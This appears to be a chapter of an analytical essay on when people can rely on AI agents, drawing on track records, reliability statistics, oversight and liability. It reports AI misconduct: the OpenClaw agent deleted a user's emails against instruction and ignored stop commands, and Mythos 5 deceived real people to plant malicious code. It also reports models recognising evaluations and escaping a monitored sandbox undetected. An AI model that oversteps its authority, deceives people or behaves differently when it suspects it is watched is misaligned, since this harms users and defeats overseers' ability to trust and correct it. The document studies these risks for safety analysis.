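Real copies of a model don't always act alike, because users give them different tasks and models usually choose their words partly at random. People can also use models from several developers, but this helps less than they might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed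 more, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some of those models may have seen some of the answers in training, which makes the figures less reliable.

Agreement between models can also look more suspicious than it is. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models may agree because both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model independently gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. Each is right half the time overall, so someone who ignored difficulty would expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 50% of questions. The actual figure is 82%. Such agreement doesn't show that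 the models copied something from each other, but a second model is still a poor backup if it fails on the same hard questions as the first.

Choosing models that work differently may make them less likely to fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how differently 38 models write by compressing pairs of their answers together. Two texts that share many patterns take up much less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. Pairs of models that differed more on this measure gave the same wrong answers less often on ten unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, excess agreement was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different, so even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict.

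Firms that each have little power over job applicants can have a lot together if their judgements are correlated. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of the applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so they weren't necessarily all treated unfairly. But an unfair rejection by one firm usually does limited harm because the applicant can apply to others, and that protection weakens when the firms' judgements are correlated. Firms may still use a shared scoring rule because it can look best to each of them while making society as a whole worse off, according to a summary of earlier work by Kleinberg and Raghavan in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026).

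### How much power AI agents have in 2026

A chatbot that only answers questions can do little directly, but an agent with a password can do whatever the account allows, and developers increasingly build agents to work for long periods without help. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to do it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that the longest software tasks a model could complete about half the time went from five hours to about 12 in two and a half months, though the true value of the later figure could have been anywhere from five to 66 hours. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

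Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such tests favour tidy tasks whose results a computer can check. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths estimated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than those the same models manage inside OpenAI. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but fail at 75% of one kind of complex coding task. These findings are good reasons to doubt that agents can already replace researchers, but weaker reasons to think that agents have little power, because an agent can do damage without being good at its job.

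In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an agent called OpenClaw to a real email account. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), Yue had told it to suggest what to delete and wait for approval. The inbox was so large that the agent had to condense it to fit its working memory, and the rule about waiting apparently got lost. The agent began deleting messages, and Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer.

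An agent would not need to be brilliant or hostile to do this damage. This one had full access to an email account, deleted emails faster than Yue could cross the room, and kept going after being told to stop. The loss was small because only one copy of the agent was running, on one inbox. SmarterArticles also reports a test by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of runs.

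AI agents are easy to copy. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, thinks some programmers may already be running hundreds or thousands of them. AI also has many users. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the company passed that number in July. Most of these people presumably ask for advice rather than give an AI their passwords, but a mistake in widely used advice can still spread quickly.

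Today's agents have only a modest ability to resist correction, because people control the computers that run the agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that the company's people still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. However, the people in charge may not notice that anything needs correcting. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with an AI agent on a statistical problem that had several reasonable solutions. The experimenters chose at random which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. The trial shows that having a person make the final decision is a weaker limit than it sounds, though it doesn't show that experts would accept a bad option, since all the options were defensible.

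An AI agent with access to company systems has more reach than a dog, works much faster and exists in many copies. It usually has less reach than a large firm, but it is faster and easier to copy than any firm. Step 4 of the reliance argument holds for limited power only if people keep such an agent's reach small and can still stop it in time.

### Keeping the limits on

The best reply to worries about AI's power is that people can often limit it. An agent has a password, for example, only because somebody gave it one. Jones (2026), in a lecture at Gresham College, compares an AI system to a well-trained dog that obeys reliably until it sees a squirrel. Training is not enough then, and the dog has to be held back by something like a lead, which works whatever the dog thinks about squirrels.

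Yue's rule was an instruction in the agent's working memory, so unlike a dog's lead, it worked only if the agent kept it and interpreted it as Yue did. If the mail account had let the agent read messages but not delete them, that limit would have held even after the agent lost the rule. This is a strong reason to put limits outside the system, where it can't remove them by improving its own design, as *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* recommends.

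External limits work best when they are easy to state in code, such as "no deleting" or "no payments above £50". "Do nothing harmful" is much harder, because something has to decide what counts as harmful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes leaving some of those decisions to classifiers, programs that sort an agent's proposed actions into safe and dangerous. A classifier may well catch more dangerous actions than a tired user who approves nearly everything. But it has categories of its own, and if it resembles the agent, it may miss the same dangers. Kim and colleagues found a version of this problem when they used one language model to mark another's answers. The marker overrated weaker models, partly because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself.

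A different reply is that AI will gain power slowly, whatever it can do in a laboratory. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects on society. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but the drugs still have to go through clinical trials that take years. They also want society to become more resilient, so that it can absorb failures, and treat making AI models behave well as only one defence among several. In the formula, backups reduce *d* and a practised emergency team reduces *t*, even if the agent itself is no safer.

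Their argument is convincing for hospitals and other institutions that adopt technology carefully, but less convincing for harm, which can often happen without the steps that slow down benefits. A new drug has to pass a trial before it can help anyone, but OpenClaw didn't need anyone's approval to start emptying an inbox. Even Yue, an expert, gave it access after it had behaved well on a test account for a few weeks. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect highly capable models to be widely available, so an organisation's own caution will not protect it from other people's agents.

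Limits also reduce how much work an agent can save. If a person has to check every action, the agent can work no faster than the person can check. Suppose a lawyer needs 50 minutes to write a letter and ten to check one that an agent has written. The agent can make the lawyer at most five times as productive, even if it writes each letter in a second, and a better model raises that ceiling only if its letters take less time to check. Isolating an agent from the rest of a computer system avoids constant checking, but somebody then has to set up access for each new task. Firms that accept these limits compete with firms that don't, and the makers of AI tools respond to what customers want. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that the company's coding agent will normally work without step-by-step approval.

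Many jobs allow limits that are easier to impose. A mail program can keep deleted messages for a month, and a company can try a new model on 1% of its customers before giving it to the rest. Both limits rely on having time to notice a mistake and undo it, so they don't work for a program that has to block a cyberattack within seconds, or for an email that has already gone to the wrong person.

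## Repeated interaction and track records

When a mail program keeps deleted messages for a month, its user has a month to notice a mistake. People who deal with the same agent for years have far longer to notice one.

Repeated dealings can give an agent an incentive to be reliable and give others evidence that it will be. A baker who sells stale bread today may lose tomorrow's customers, and so has an incentive to sell fresh bread. A customer who has bought good bread there for ten years also has evidence that tomorrow's will be good, whatever the baker's motives. That evidence is the baker's track record, the observed history of successes and failures. A new baker has the incentive but no track record, while an alarm clock can build up a track record even though it has nothing to gain by ringing on time.

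### Repetition as an incentive

Game theorists study this incentive with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two parties each choose to cooperate or cheat. Suppose a restaurant buys fish from the same supplier every week. The supplier can send fresh fish or pass off old fish as fresh, and the restaurant can pay in full or invent a reason to underpay. If both are honest, each earns *R*, the reward for cooperating. If both cheat, each earns *P*, the punishment. If only one cheats, the cheat earns *T*, the temptation, and the victim earns less than *P*. *T* is greater than *R*, and *R* is greater than *P*. If they were only going to meet once, each party would do better by cheating, whatever the other did.

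Now suppose they expect to meet every week, and the restaurant stays honest until the supplier cheats but never cooperates again after that. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be the value today of a pound that the supplier expects next week. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is lower if the supplier is impatient or if the relationship may end before next week. An honest supplier can look forward to

*R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − *δ*).

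A supplier who cheats now gets *T* once and *P* from then on, which is worth

*T* + *δP* + *δ*²*P* + … = *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*).

Honesty pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *δ*) and rearranging gives

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

The top of the fraction is what the supplier gains by cheating once. With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. A patient supplier therefore does at least as well by being honest as by cheating if the relationship has at least an even chance of lasting another week.

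This result depends on the punishment. If the supplier can move to another town, where nobody has heard about the old fish, and still earn 3 a week, then 3 replaces *P* and the threshold rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 3) = 1. No real future is that certain, so cheating is always more profitable. If the restaurant instead discovers each act of cheating with probability *q*, and otherwise carries on as before, the threshold with these payoffs is 1/(1 + *q*), which is 0.5 when discovery is certain and 0.91 when the chance of discovery is one in ten. Wells Fargo's customers could have punished the bank by leaving, but many didn't know about the accounts it had opened in their names.

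The incentive fits firms and traders who meet regularly in a market, but it hardly fits guide dogs. A guide dog refuses to step in front of a car because its trainers rewarded it for stopping until stopping became a habit, not because it wants to keep its job. A payroll program has no stake in anything, though the company that sells it does.

An AI model may have little future to protect. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5, and by November the company had released Mythos 5.2. If a model cared only about what happened while it was in service, its discount factor would fall towards zero as its replacement approached. A known retirement date would make cooperation even harder to sustain, because on the last day the model would have no later punishment to fear and would gain by cheating. Both sides can foresee this, so good behaviour on the day before would bring no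 later benefit either, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation on every earlier day.

The threat of withdrawing from future interactions works only if an AI model cares about its future, and game theory can't establish whether it does. A model that pursues only its current task gives no weight to later ones (a discount factor of zero), so the threat won't change its behavior. Developers can retrain a model that misbehaves, but retraining works by changing its habits, as treats change a dog's, and it can also teach the model to seek the reward for its own sake.

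The developer, however, has customers and expects to keep them, so the repeated game does apply to AI, but mostly to the companies that make it. Even a company with a strong incentive to sell well-behaved models has to know how to make them, and customers can punish only the misbehaviour they discover.

Giving a model a longer future would not solve the problem. A cashier who plans to rob the safe may work honestly for years until somebody hands over the keys. When an agent behaves well because it expects punishment otherwise, the incentive can make its good record weaker evidence of what it will do once it no longer expects to be punished.

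### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails on a fraction *p* of occasions, independently each time. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find out how high *p* could be before a clean run became surprising, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

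*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, if an agent has had no failures in *n* trials, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. An agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit on the failure rate is one in 1,000. If a billion people each asked the agent one question, that rate would mean a million failures. The true number may be zero, but 3,000 trials can't distinguish zero from several hundred thousand. A tester would need three billion clean trials to lower the limit to one failure in a billion uses.

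The rule also gives a surprisingly weak guarantee for guide dogs. A team that crosses ten roads a day makes 3,000 crossings in ten months. Even if none goes wrong, the record still allows for about three serious mistakes in the next 3,000. No handler would accept that risk, so handlers must be relying on more than their own dog's accident record. They know how the school's earlier dogs have done, and they see small errors, such as stopping a little late, long before a fatal one.

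The removal test supports this. If a handler got a different, unfamiliar dog from an unknown source every morning, it would be reckless to follow one into traffic, even though the dogs might have the same concepts as any guide dog. If the dogs all came from one good school, the handler would have less to fear, because the school's record would partly replace each dog's own.

### Why nobody can test software to extreme reliability

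Engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of more than a million years before its first failure. Testers who ran 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure, which would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

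They did find an exception. If a system makes *K* decisions an hour, each test takes *τ* hours, a mission lasts *t* hours and the permitted chance of failure is *F*, the expected testing time is about

*τKt*/*F*.

A flight computer may make ten decisions a second, and nobody can slow it down to make testing easier. But a system that made one decision a month, each testable in a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing. Butler and Finelli thought few critical systems were like this. They also pointed out that somebody has to work out whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

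Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough. In one experiment, removing the first few bugs from a program cut its failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. Based on a line fitted to this progress, reaching the reliability that an aircraft needs would have required removing 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing software for longer brings diminishing returns. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Testers of one command and control system had to run it almost 12 times as long to make the average time between failures 3.7 times as long. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about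 once in 5,000 years of running.

They also give a simple rule for a program that has never failed. For someone with no other information, the chance that it runs for a further time *t* after a clean run of *t*₀ is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, it would already need to have run that long without failing. The tester could start with a strong belief that the program is reliable, but then most of the final confidence comes from that belief, which needs its own justification.

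These results don't show that extremely reliable software is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone exchanges that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' lost service a year, until a large outage in January 1990. People learned how reliable the exchanges were by using many of them for a long time. This is reasonable for telephones, since a dropped call does little harm, but collecting data this way on an aircraft or a nuclear plant could kill the people doing it.

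*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. Engineers therefore also prefer simple designs, change trusted designs in small steps, and sometimes prove mathematically that a program matches its specification. Most of these other methods are weak for a large neural network, because it is complex, developers often change it a great deal between versions, and nobody has written a specification of "behaves well" that could be used in a proof.

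### Same situations, same agent

The rule of three assumes that the next trial will be like the previous ones. The agent has to go on meeting the same mixture of situations. Suppose a fraction *u* of real uses belong to a kind that never came up in testing. The real failure rate is then

(1 − *u*)*p*₁ + *up*₂,

where *p*₁ is the rate for the tested kinds and *p*₂ the rate for the new kind. A clean record limits *p*₁ and gives no information about *p*₂. If only 2% of uses are new and the agent fails at half of them, it fails at least once in 100 uses, ten times the limit that 3,000 clean trials seemed to establish.

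For dogs, the bag with 13 kg of explosive was a situation of this kind. But a guide dog meets a limited range of situations, and its handler knows to take extra care after moving to a new city. Software can be harder to judge. A bridge that has carried a 40-tonne lorry will carry a 20-tonne one, so engineers can test the worst load and infer the rest. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software has no such continuity, because a particular combination of harmless inputs can make it fail. They add that the same operating system can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knew how to predict its performance at the second from tests at the first.

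The problem is even worse for general-purpose AI, because users keep finding new things to ask it. The nearest thing to a representative sample is a collection of millions of last year's requests, which a developer can use to test a model. That sample goes out of date as people give the model longer tasks and access to more accounts, which they tend to do because it has performed well on short tasks.

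For a track record to remain a good guide, the agent must also stay the same. A dog changes slowly, and its handler will probably notice its hearing getting worse. A program doesn't wear out, so an old version of a payroll program is more stable than any dog, but updates can change how it behaves. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can add a new fault worse than the one it removed, and that the only way to be sure from experience that it hasn't is to run the repaired program for a long time.

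AI developers can freeze a model just as exactly, but they usually replace it, and even the same model may behave differently with new instructions or tools. One way round this is to treat the whole series of models as the thing with the record. Anthropic does this in part of its risk report, where it argues that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden faults in the new ones unlikely. Littlewood and Strigini had a formula for such arguments. If a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, someone with no other information should give it a chance of

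(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

of succeeding again. Ten good models in a row would give the eleventh an 11-in-12 chance, which is far too low if failure would be a catastrophe. Even that figure assumes that the new model is similar to the old ones, and the risk report lists the possibility that models change suddenly with scale among its limitations. Anthropic does not depend on the earlier models alone. It also argues from its training methods and from direct tests of the new models.

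### When an agent recognises a test

A test record is a poor guide to real use if the agent can tell when it is being tested and behaves differently. Dogs seem to notice some tests, and some handlers thought their dogs expected a reward for anything odd. This can distort a dog's results, but a dog doesn't pass a test in order to misbehave later. An ordinary program can't behave differently in tests unless somebody makes it do so. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars, whose software recognised the conditions of an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. On the road, the cars polluted far more.

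With AI models, nobody has to write such a rule. A model's training text includes material about AI tests, so it may recognize an artificial scenario. Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, right or wrong, that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

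Suppose a model completes 3,000 tests without misbehaving but suspects it is being tested in 96% of them. If its behaviour might depend on that suspicion, only the other 120 tests are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. By the rule of three, the upper limit on its failure rate in unsuspecting use is then 3/120, or one in 40, rather than one in 1,000. Another 3,000 tests of the same kind without misbehaviour would lower the limit only to one in 80.

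None of this proves bad intent. A model can consider that a situation might be a test without concluding that it is, and in these cases that conclusion would have been right. A driver who recognises an examiner may still drive as usual. If a model also suspects a test during much of its ordinary work, and behaves well there for whatever reason, its test record may be a fair guide to its ordinary behaviour. The 96% figure means only that the tests can't distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well when it thinks it is being watched. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for deception, adds that more capable models will probably be better at hiding their awareness of tests.

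In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises Anthropic for publishing too little about how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Anthropic reviewed transcripts of its behavioural tests using tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But the company gave little or no estimate of how much better or worse those choices were than they would otherwise have been.

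In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software by deceiving real people who had nothing to do with the test. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the episode. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A belief that nothing is real might make a model careless, or the stated belief might be an excuse that has little influence on what the model does. Either way, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when the model has said that it is in a simulation.

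Specialists can disagree about what caused an improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but that Anthropic and the institute differ over whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of being tested. If it was better training, users will benefit from the improvement too.

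The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real use. That was in April, and the 96% figure came from a later model, so testers may have to keep making their tests more realistic as models get better at recognising them.

### Copies and replays

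In other respects, AI can have a far better record than any dog, because testers can run thousands of copies of a model at once. Bringing the limit down to one failure in a billion takes three billion trials. If each trial takes one second, 10,000 copies could finish them in three and a half days. The trials would have to differ from one another and be typical of real use, and something would have to judge three billion answers. This is expensive but possible for tasks with answers that a computer can check.

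Testers can also replay a model's failure. When the two dogs walked past the bag, the agency had to arrange new searches with seven dogs, which kept learning, so the later results depended partly on the earlier searches. A copy of a model starts every trial in the same state, with no memory of the previous one. Researchers can change one detail, run the scene 1,000 times, and see whether the detail mattered, which nobody could do with a dog or a bank. Järviniemi and colleagues used simulations in this way.

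AI developers also keep far more written records of their systems' behavior than anyone keeps for animals. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million stored transcripts for cases where its models had broken into real computer systems. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. In all four, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the open internet.

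A large record is useful only if somebody notices the failures in it. Anthropic's earlier search of 141,000 transcripts had missed a batch, and the fourth incident was in that batch. If a monitor catches only a fraction *c* of failures, then a record with no known failures in *n* trials limits the failure rate to about

3/(*cn*).

With a monitor that catches half the failures, testers need twice as many trials to reach the same limit.

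In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind the institute's December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make AI agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. In one experiment, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed area meant to restrict what a program can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which made up 64% of all runs. The model was also a test version with its safeguards switched off, so the figure measures what it can do rather than how often it would do it. Even so,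 the result gives anyone reading a clean record a reason to ask how many failures the monitor would have caught.

### Waymo's driving record

Driverless taxis are the best example so far of a track record that supports reliance on a learned system. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs them in several American cities. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that by September its cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had been in 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over that distance. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the reduction at 82%. The two figures imply about 185 such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,025. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*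 (2026) reports that the company puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95%.

Waymo has an interest in these numbers, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is roughly 64 crashes instead of 203, a difference too large to be luck. It is less clear that the comparison is fair. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data for driverless cars is much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. The advantage also varies by place, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception.

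Waymo's record largely satisfies the assumptions behind the rule of three. The cars do one job on roads the company has chosen, so tomorrow's traffic will be much like today's. The record comes from real passenger journeys, so there is no separate test in which the car could behave differently. Crashes are also hard to overlook. The weak point is that Waymo updates its software, so a series of versions drove the 271 million miles, and a bad update could affect every car at once.

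Waymo is a good example for the reliance argument because people could collect this evidence without knowing whether the software's concept of a cyclist matches a person's. Like the results of a drug trial, though, the evidence supports reliance only for the use people have measured.

Even Waymo's record is too short to measure the rate of the worst outcomes well. If its cars had driven all 271 million miles without a death, the rule of three would still put the upper limit at about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the average on American roads. Most of the evidence comes from less serious crashes, on the reasonable assumption that a car that has few of them will also have few fatal ones. Total harm can also rise while the record improves. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that the company's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as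 its fleet grew, although the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor.

### Evaluators inside the companies

General-purpose models have no public record comparable to Waymo's. Outsiders have mostly tested finished models shortly before release and relied on the developer's word for everything that happened earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines Anthropic's August assessment using only the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, though it cut nothing.

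The terms of outside evaluators' access changed in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and that Anthropic could require narrow cuts to their reports but could not veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes the idea as independent evaluators who work inside the developer and test its safety claims.

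Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught some recent incidents, because the incidents happened much earlier in development. A developer's own staff use its models for months before the public can, and a model could do serious damage during that time. Many risks also depend as much on the company as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover every place where the model is working. Apollo is now being paid or invited to do the work it argues for, but its argument is sound.

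Embedded evaluators can make a model's track record more informative. They may see how the model behaves in ordinary internal work, where there are fewer cues that it is being tested. They can compare early versions with later ones. They can also look for failures that the company did not count, which matters because a clean record may only mean that nobody looked. But they can't make the record longer, so they will still miss very rare failures.

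The METR visitors' access also depends on Anthropic's consent. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners because it dislikes their findings.

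## Legal accountability

The law gives bank examiners the right to stay in a bank even when its managers don't want them there. It also determines who pays when a bank, a dog or a machine does harm. A court can make a dog's owner pay for a bite without understanding how the dog thinks. Having to pay gives the owner a reason to buy a stronger lead, which restrains the dog whether or not it understands the law.

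### Keepers and employers

Under common law, the judge-made law that England and most American states share, liability for harm done by an animal depends on the kind of animal. Someone who keeps a tiger has strict liability, meaning they pay if it mauls somebody, however carefully they built the cage. The keeper of a domestic animal traditionally had strict liability only if they knew that this particular animal was dangerous, which a dog's owner might learn from its first bite. Legislators have changed this rule for dogs in many places. In California, the owner generally pays for a bite even if the dog had never hurt anyone before. In England, the keeper of a dog that kills sheep usually pays even if they didn't know it chased sheep.

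Companies are liable for harm that employees cause in the course of their work, even if managers chose and supervised them carefully. Lawyers call this *respondeat superior*, "let the master answer". The employee is also liable, and prosecutors can charge the company, the person or both. Carrie Tolstedt of Wells Fargo, for example, pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination. Shareholders normally lose only what they invested, but judges can order those who used the company to hide a fraud, or left it with almost no money, to pay more.

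The removal test suggests that this safeguard matters much more for companies than for guide dogs. If nobody could sue over a guide dog, its handler would still have a strong reason to keep it well trained, because its mistakes in traffic could injure or kill the handler. A bank's managers don't share its customers' losses in the same way. Without courts or regulators, a bank with the same staff and concepts could refuse to return its customers' deposits, restrained only by concern for its reputation and its employees' consciences.

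### When a penalty deters

Suppose that a wrong brings a gain of *G*, the chance of getting caught is *q*, and the penalty is *S*. Somebody who cares only about money will hold back if

*qS* > *G*.

If an offence would gain someone £1 million and the chance of getting caught is 10%, the penalty has to be more than £10 million to deter it. This condition resembles the threshold for honesty in repeated games, except that a court, rather than a disappointed customer, imposes the loss.

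Now suppose that the wrongdoer has only £2 million that a court could take, including the gain. The judge can order a payment of £10 million or £10 billion, but the expected loss is still 10% of £2 million, or £200,000. The offence therefore makes an average profit of £800,000, and only a detection rate above 50% would deter this person. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the judgment-proof problem, in which people who can't pay for the harm they do have too little reason to avoid it.

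The same problem makes firms careless. Say a safeguard costs £500,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a £100 million accident from 2% to 1%. It prevents £1 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth buying. But a firm with only £2 million to lose would reduce its own expected loss by just £20,000 a year, so it would not buy it.

Governments can require a firm that couldn't pay for the harm it might cause to hold more money or buy insurance, and the insurer may then insist on safeguards. Criminal law also helps, because a penniless thief may still fear prison. *Respondeat superior* lets the victim of an employee who has little money sue a richer employer.

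Legal remedies stop working well when the harm is too large for anyone to pay for. A company worth £1 trillion that risks doing £50 trillion of damage can pay for at most 2% of it. If the disaster would leave no working courts, the expected penalty is zero, so the threat of a lawsuit can't do much to prevent it.

The penalty would have to come before the disaster. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been far worse. Suppose the same carelessness can cause either a small accident or a disaster with £1 trillion of harm that the company couldn't pay for, and the small accident is 1,000 times as likely. Adding £1 billion to the damages for each small accident would give the company the same expected cost as if it had to pay for the disaster. But a court would have to guess that ratio, and the disaster might come first. Regulators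 can avoid both problems by punishing the risky conduct itself, as the police do when they fine speeding drivers who haven't hit anyone.

### Pomeranians, wolves and employees

In *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, a July 2026 interview in the Harvard Gazette, Jordi Weinstock, who teaches at Harvard Law School, proposes a framework for AI agents based on dogs and their wild relatives. Weinstock sorts agents by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated" they are, meaning whether a responsible party controls them.

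| | Less dangerous | More dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Clear owner | Pomeranian: an airline chatbot that promised a discount | Pit bull: a military AI system |
| No clear owner | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code | Wolf: an agent that empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

In 2024, Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay damages.

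Weinstock means a wolf in the forest, with nobody to sue, whereas the wolf of common law is captive and has a keeper, who is under the strictest rule of all. Some AI agents may come to resemble the wild wolf because they work under so many layers of other agents that nobody can trace them to a person. Others may be more like strays, still running long after somebody set them a task and forgot about them. But an agent needs a computer to run, and somebody usually owns or pays for that computer. Most of these agents therefore probably have a keeper, and the practical problem for the victim is identifying the keeper.

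As one remedy, Weinstock suggests that a bank's website could turn away any agent that lacks a tag naming its owner, like the one on a dog's collar. Weinstock also thinks that AI agents may eventually need something like incorporation, so that people can take them to court.

In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) argues that comparing AI systems to animals adds little. Nobody can reliably say which AI systems are wild and which are tame, because their decisions are opaque, and both labels would probably lead to strict liability anyway. Animals also have their own needs and desires, while people build AI systems to serve human purposes. Lior prefers to treat the AI system as an employee with no money, so that whoever controls it is the principal and pays for the harm it does, even if they were careful.

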